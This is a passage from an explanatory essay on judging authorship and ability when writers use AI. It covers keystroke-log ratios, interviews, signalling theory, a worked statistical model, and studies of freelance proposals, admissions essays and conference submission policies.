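- *HA*, the words the student added
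- *HD*, the student's own words that the student later deleted
- *GP*, the words pasted from ChatGPT
- *GD*, the pasted words that the student later deleted

The Human Contribution Ratio (HCR) is the student's share of the words in the finished essay:

HCR = (HA − HD) / ((HA − HD) + (GP − GD))

The Human Edit Ratio (HER) is the student's share of all the adding and deleting that led to it, in which only pasted words count for the machine:

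HER = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD)

Suppose Maya types 500 words and deletes 100 of them, then pastes 300 from ChatGPT and deletes 100 of those. She keeps 400 of her own words and 200 of ChatGPT's, so her HCR is 400/600, or 0.67. Her HER is 700/1,000, or 0.70. The table compares her with two invented classmates.

| Student | HA | HD | GP | GD | HCR | HER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya mixes her own words with pasted ones | 500 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
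| Tom writes a draft, then replaces it with ChatGPT's polished version | 400 | 400 | 420 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Ines retypes an essay from a chatbot on her phone | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

HER counts Tom's draft as his work, while HCR leaves it out. HER also counts cuts to machine text as the student's work, which neither of the surprisal-based contribution scores does. But it counts every cut the same way, so a student who pastes 1,000 words and deletes 900 at random gets an HER of 0.47.

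Jelson and colleagues used both ratios to sort the students into four groups. The 37 "Lead Authors" wrote nearly all of their final text, and 26 of them kept no ChatGPT text at all. The 15 "Collaborators" mixed their own words and ChatGPT's about evenly. The 11 "Drafters", like Tom, wrote a draft but ended up with mostly ChatGPT's words, and the 14 "Vibe Writers" pasted in an essay from ChatGPT and hardly changed it. The finished essays could not have separated the last two groups, whose average HCRs were 0.09 and 0.01, but their average HERs were far apart, at 0.64 and 0.06.

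The ratios are still based on words, not ideas. One Lead Author pasted the assignment into ChatGPT, took ideas from the answer and then wrote the essay alone, so the figures make it look as if they did all the thinking. A student classed as a Collaborator had ChatGPT write the first draft, adopted its position and made small changes to match their own style. Jelson and colleagues noticed both cases only because they replayed the sessions and read the chats. Even that would not reveal Ines's use of a chatbot, because the log did not include it.

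### Asking the author, or watching

Interviews can reveal some of what logs don't record, but they are better evidence of who came up with the ideas than of who wrote the prose. Rosa could explain why her customs officer hesitates and which endings she rejected, even though a model wrote most of the sentences. Her friend, who wrote every sentence from a model's outline, could defend his choice of words but might struggle to explain why the story needed an eighth scene.

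An interview is also easy to prepare for. Anyone who has spent a weekend studying a machine-written story can discuss its themes, while an honest author may be nervous or have forgotten. The Caine reviewers asked in October 2026 about work that Kundizeza had finished in June 2025. Good questions draw on material that is not in the published text, such as a character who appears in the second draft and disappears from the third. A person who wrote both drafts should have something to say about this character, who would be unfamiliar to someone who had read only the published story.

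Supervised writing provides the strongest record of authorship because someone else watches the whole process and can prevent the use of AI. It is practical for a school essay but not for a novel that takes three years. Supervising an author after an accusation shows what they can write now, but not how they wrote the disputed piece.

### Who bears the cost

Drafts are limited evidence of authorship because they can be forged. A chatbot can turn a finished story into a plausible rough draft in seconds, and the dates on a file come from the computer's clock, which its owner can change. Version histories on a company's servers are harder to backdate, and messages that other people received at the time are harder still.

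Honest writers often have no records to show, because some write by hand, some overwrite a single file, and some lose a laptop. If, say, a quarter of honest authors and half of dishonest ones have no drafts, missing drafts only double the odds of dishonesty, which is far too little to prove it. If machine-written entries were rare, a prize that treated missing drafts as proof would mostly penalise honest writers.

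Typing logs are also unfair to people whose typing is unusual. Condrey lists people who dictate and so produce no keystrokes while composing, two-finger typists, second-language writers, children, people with motor impairments, and blind writers who use screen readers. The method's thresholds are based overwhelmingly on data from people writing in Latin script and may not fit Arabic or Japanese.

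Writers may dislike being recorded even when the logs describe their work correctly. Typing rhythm can identify a person, so Condrey proposes rounding each interval between keystrokes to 5 milliseconds, which blurs the rhythm but preserves the long pauses. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026) summarises an earlier study of an introductory programming course that required a keystroke logger. Most students viewed the logger positively and some forgot it was there, but a small share found it invasive, and its main harm was anxiety. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people who checked certificates on their platform and 30 whose writing was recorded. The checkers rated the evidence 4.36 out of 5 on questions such as fairness and trust. The writers gave 3.73 on a different set of questions, and some were uneasy about how detailed the recording was.

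## Judging a person's ability from work that may be assisted

Even a complete log of how a student mixed her own words with ChatGPT's would not show how well she writes without it, which is often what the reader of her essay wants to know. A teacher who assigns an essay on automation to thirty students wants to find out what each of them can do. Admissions officers and employers also read applications as evidence about people they have never met. All of these readers rely on a link between the quality of a piece of work and the skill of the person who submits it, and assistance can weaken that link even if nobody breaks a rule.

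### Why good work used to show skill

In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of *signalling*, an action signals ability if it is easier for able people than for others, so that only able people find it worth doing. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies this theory to job applications.

Suppose a good 3,000-word story takes a skilled writer 20 hours and an unskilled one 200, and both would spend up to 60 hours to get a place on a writing course. The skilled writer finishes the story and the unskilled one doesn't try. The course can select skilled writers by admitting whoever sends a good story, without testing anyone. If a model lets both people produce the story in an hour, both apply, and the course can no longer tell them apart by their stories.

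A demanding task shows ability only if it takes less skilled people more effort than skilled people. Making applicants to a course copy out their stories by hand would add hours of work for everybody and reveal nothing about their skill.

Saunders (2026) points out in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* that people who spent months on a manuscript usually came to know its strengths and weaknesses better than anyone else. Editors could therefore assume that authors were able to answer questions about their own work.

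### How much assistance can hide

A simple model shows how quickly writing can become weaker evidence of ability. Suppose the quality of a piece of writing is the sum of the writer's skill and other influences, such as the subject, the time available and luck. Among the applicants, skill has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 points, and the other influences together have one of 5. If skill and the other influences are unrelated, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to 100 + 25 = 125. Skill accounts for 100 of the 125, so *r²*, the share of the variation in quality that goes with skill, is 0.80.

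If everyone uses a language model that helps weak writers a great deal and strong ones little, ten extra points of skill might add only three points to the finished work. The variance due to skill then falls to 3², or 9, while the other influences still contribute 25, so the new *r²* is 9/34, or about 0.26. If skill and the other influences follow bell curves, the better of two pieces comes from the more skilled writer about 85% of the time without assistance and 67% with it.

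Reading more work from each person helps, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A reader would need about 11 assisted pieces per writer to learn as much about the writer's ability as they used to learn from one unaided piece. Reading more doesn't correct for advantages that persist from piece to piece, such as paying for a better model.

The fall to 0.26 depends on the assumption that assistance shrinks the effect of skill and changes nothing else. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

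| What assistance does | Spread due to skill | Spread due to other influences | *r²* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaided work) | 10 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Shrinks the effect of skill | 3 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Shrinks it, while some people have better models than others | 3 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| Shrinks skill and other influences equally | 3 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Increases the effect of skill by half | 15 | 5 | 0.90 |

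If assistance shrank all the differences between pieces by the same proportion, the pieces would look much more alike, but a perfect reader would learn as much about ability as before. Real readers would learn less, because they make mistakes that do not shrink with the differences.

Assistance widens the differences when using it well takes skill. For example, a model's draft may contain flaws that only a good writer notices, or the model may do the routine work and leave the hard decisions to the person. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of the research, describes a study in which AI took over employees' repetitive initial work, freeing them for harder problems, and the benefits depended on their skill. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* cites an analysis of many experiments in which the results of working with AI varied widely, partly with the relative strengths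 of the person and the machine. The multiplier of 0.3 is therefore an illustration, and the real one has to be measured for each task.

The model also assumes that everyone uses assistance, which is unrealistic for a prize that forbids it. Suppose half the entrants break the ban, regardless of skill, and that AI adds 15 points to an average writer's work. An honest writer whose skill is 10 points above average scores 10 points above the unaided average, while a cheat whose skill is 10 points below average scores 12 points above it. In this mixed pool, *r²* is about 0.31. The ban barely improves the evidence, and it puts honest writers at a disadvantage.

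### Who gains from a model's ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that access to GPT-4's ideas almost eliminated the gap in story ratings between more and less creative writers. The 293 writers first took a short creativity test that asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. Each then wrote an eight-sentence story for young readers. About a third worked alone, while the others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times, but wrote the stories themselves. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

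For writers with low test scores, access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings by up to 10.7% for novelty, 11.5% for usefulness (roughly, how suitable and publishable the story was) and 26.6% for how well written it was. The writers with the highest scores gained almost nothing. The two groups ended up level, so ratings of the assisted stories were almost no guide to whatever the test measures. However, the test only asks people to list unrelated words, which is a small part of storytelling, and an eight-sentence story gives a writer little room to show other skills.

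The assisted stories were also more alike. One AI idea increased the average story's similarity to the others in its group by about a tenth of the range of similarity among the unaided stories. A jury would have had smaller differences to judge by, and less of that difference would have come from the writers' own creativity.

### Job proposals after language models

Galdin and Silbert looked for the same effect in a real market. On Freelancer.com, employers post small coding jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The researchers used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted its job.

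Before language models were in wide use, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better helped a freelancer as much as cutting the price by about $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. The average proposal took less than two minutes to write, so employers were hardly rewarding fine prose. A tailored proposal showed that the freelancer had put effort into applying, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

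In jobs posted after March 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and a better-tailored proposal no longer predicted a five-star result. The time a freelancer spent on the application still predicted it almost as well as before. Diligent freelancers apparently still did better work, but employers could not see the time spent and could no longer infer it from the text. Showing employers the time might help for a while, but applicants could learn to inflate it by leaving the page open.

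Galdin and Silbert estimated how this affects hiring by fitting an economic model to the earlier data and then simulating hiring without the proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to charge more, so they were hired less when employers had little besides price to judge them by.

That is an extreme case, in which proposals carry no information. Proposals were always a weaker guide to ability than unaided work is in the worked model. Before language models, the estimated correlation between a proposal's score and its writer's ability was 0.55, an *r²* of about 0.30. Losing even this rough guide had a large effect on who got work in the simulation.

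Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same site actually behaved. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a tailored cover letter. Freelancers whose earlier letters were poorly tailored improved the most. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations with the employer) fell by 52%. Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, which is based on past jobs, and the score's correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

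That shift makes sense for employers, but it favours established freelancers over newcomers, who have no past jobs to show. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs during the five months after the launch. Employers may have coped well at first, but these totals don't measure whether more able people were getting the work.

### Admissions essays

University applications rely on writing more heavily, and their rules are often stricter. Isley and colleagues, whose data on old essays suggested that GPTZero rarely flags human-written essays, also studied applications sent after ChatGPT's release. The programme made applicants sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56% of applicants nevertheless sent at least one essay that GPTZero classed as written mainly by AI. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic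 ones.

Application essays improved after ChatGPT arrived, especially those by international applicants. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity, with less in substance, such as evidence of leadership. The researchers scored the essays with a language model, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with admissions officers' ratings. Readers normally judge writing ability by grammar, style and clarity, so the essays have probably become a worse guide to it. AI use was mostly unrelated to applicants' scores on standardised tests, so detecting it would show that an applicant had broken a promise but would reveal little about their academic ability.

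Although the AI-written essays were better, each one went with a chance of admission 7.7 percentage points lower in 2023 and 2024. Most of that gap came from other differences between the applicants. After adjusting for about 400 characteristics, including grades and work experience, the gap fell to 1.5 points per essay. Comparing essays of equal quality raised it to 2.6 points, or about 6 points for a typical AI user, who sent more than two such essays. Some unmeasured difference, such as how much applicants cared about this programme, could still explain part of it.

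The programme did not run detectors on the essays, so any deliberate penalty came from readers' suspicions. In a separate test with equal numbers of likely human and AI essays, admissions officers told them apart with an AUROC of 0.70, better than chance but far below detection software. Even among essays of similar measured quality, the officers gave lower marks to those they suspected were AI-generated. About a third of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale were human-written according to GPTZero. Some applicants who did not use AI were therefore probably marked down because officers suspected they had.

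A much larger study examines originality rather than polish. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT. They propose that language models make the wording of essays more varied but the ideas more alike. DT Next's *What 370,000 college essays tell us about AI's effects on creativity* gives the example of a student who writes that a flying kite reminds her of learning to swim. Until recently, such a sentence was a good sign of creativity, because a person had to make the connection. If a chatbot can supply the surprising phrase, an admissions officer has to look for originality in the essay's ideas rather than its wording.

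### Polished papers

Scientists have long judged one another by published papers, which took months of research and writing. *What Counts as Impact?* (Turner, 2026) discusses a *PLOS Biology* essay by the biologist Ran Blekhman, who argues that anyone can now easily generate a plausible paper without doing research, so the paper has "come loose from the science" it was supposed to report. This is an argument by insiders and does not measure how many published papers have no real research behind them.

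The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. It lists 1,665 for 2027, even though new rules limit each author to five. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. Some of the extra papers may be very good, since AI now proves important theorems. But a good theorem no longer shows that the people named on the paper understand it. According to the STOC committee, AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it.

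### Testing the person as well as the work

Supervised writing removes the assistance but adds noise. Results from an hour in an examination hall depend on speed and calm as well as skill, and a novelist who needs fifteen versions of a paragraph would do badly. If such a test doubled the spread of the other influences in the worked model from 5 to 10, its *r²* would be 100/200, or 0.50. That is much lower than for good unaided work but almost twice as high as for work that everyone produced with an AI model. Schools already hold some supervised results. The admissions programme received scores from supervised graduate-admission tests, and from English tests for applicants who had not attended an English-language university.

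An oral defence tests whether someone understands the work. Like an interview about drafts, it cannot prove who wrote the text, because people can prepare for it. This limit hardly matters for some purposes. A conference, for example, wants speakers who can explain their results and answer questions, which is the aim of STOC's new rules.

Authors who submit to STOC 2027 must provide a 20- to 30-minute video about their paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear in the video and personally give the talk, explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Authors may prepare their slides with AI. If they miss the video deadline, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

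STOC's rules let both authors and reviewers use language models. Its *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantive use, but not light copy-editing, and allows only humans to be listed as authors. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly so that people stand behind their work. The committee calls all of this an experiment.

A recorded talk is a weaker test than a live one, because the presenter can read out a script that a model wrote and nobody can interrupt. It probably exposes authors who have hardly read their own paper, but not those who have studied it for a week. That may be enough for a conference, since someone who has studied a proof for a week can often explain it, but not for a university that wants to hire someone who could have found the proof.

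*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty that asks hiring departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. The cutoff gives earlier work more weight as evidence of what the candidate can do alone. The statement also asks committees to test how thoroughly the candidate understands the works they consider, for example in a "chalk talk" at the blackboard.

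The idea of reading fewer papers predates the current AI models. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes European hiring committees that ask for three papers, and funders in Germany and the Netherlands that judge a record by the few publications an applicant attaches. This was meant to stop committees from counting papers, and it also removes the reward for generating dozens of them. However, three chosen works show a person's best rather than their usual standard, and three assisted works alone would be weak evidence in the worked model. The gain has to come from questioning the applicant. Adding one assisted piece to an oral test with an *r²* of 0.50 would raise the *r²* only to about 0.58, provided the errors in the two were unrelated.

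Submission limits can be hard on newcomers. ICLR allows 20 papers per author for 2027, but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. This resembles the shift on Freelancer.com from cover letters to reputation scores. When reading everything becomes too much work, judges are tempted to rely on track records, which first-time writers don't have.

The remaining option is to allow AI and judge what people achieve with it, but the test must control for differences in tools. Fortnow asks whether departments are rewarding good prompting and access to more expensive models. In the worked model, unequal access cut *r²* from 0.26 to 0.15. An examiner can equalize access by giving everyone the same model, budget and time. Relying on candidates to disclose how they used AI is less promising. Fortnow expects people to write these disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly,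 once committees start judging by them.

### Which ability to look for

A test without AI measures unaided ability, while a test that allows AI measures the *ability to direct and select*. This is how well a person chooses what to make, instructs a model, recognises which of its attempts is good and fixes what is wrong.

Assisted work that is weak evidence of a person's unaided ability may be better evidence of their ability to direct a model. Suppose that, when everyone uses a model, the "other influences" in the worked example are skill at directing it, with a standard deviation of 4, and luck, with a standard deviation of 3. Their combined standard deviation is still 5, because 4² + 3² = 5². Of the total variance of 34, unaided skill contributes 9 and directing skill 16, so the same portfolio has an *r²* of 0.26 for unaided ability and 0.47 for the ability to direct. The split is invented,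 but it illustrates how a school and a software company could reasonably value the same assisted work differently.

Some evidence suggests that directing AI is a real skill and that it depends on the older skill of doing the work oneself. On Freelancer.com, most people who used an AI tool to write cover letters submitted its drafts with little or no change. Cui and colleagues found that those who had written better letters before the tool was introduced spent longer editing its drafts. When the same freelancer spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of a job offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. But freelancers may have edited more for jobs that suited them, so the editing did not necessarily cause the offers. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, by contrast, the most creative writers got no visible benefit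 from choosing among AI-generated ideas.

An employer whose staff will use models every day has good reason to let applicants use them in tests. A supervised essay would favour applicants who write well unaided, which they may seldom need to do in the job, and could exclude someone like Rosa, who can plan a story and spot a false ending but writes poor English. Braverman (2026) makes a related case for mathematicians in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*. If proofs are easy to produce, choosing the questions is a large part of the work, and Braverman argues that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators when they could be deciding which mathematics they want to exist.

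Schools have the strongest reason to care about unaided ability. A student has to learn to write an argument before she can tell whether a model's argument is any good, and if she had help with an essay, her teacher may not notice that she hasn't learned. Employers may also need people with unaided ability, for face-to-face work or for catching a model's mistakes. Unaided skills, such as recognising a dull paragraph, probably also stay useful longer than tricks for steering one model, which may not work on the next.

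A prize's rules on AI depend on what it exists to honour. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences decided in May 2026 that screenplays must be "human-authored" to compete for the Oscars, and it requires producers to sign an affidavit, The Next Web reports. AI tools remain eligible in visual effects, sound and editing. In contrast, 1BFS's *AI Film Award Submission Criteria*, for a $1 million prize, required entrants to use AI heavily throughout a film of seven to ten minutes and to generate the video with Google's tools. Its jury could judge what entrants had made the tools do without having to find out who drew each frame.

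*Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) urges mathematical organisations to decide now which activities they want to encourage, and to announce and reward them. In writing, a prize for unaided prose would need supervised writing or a live interview for its shortlist, because the entries alone cannot show how well their authors write without help. A prize for the best story, however the author made it, could be judged on the entries alone, and Rosa could enter it without hiding anything.
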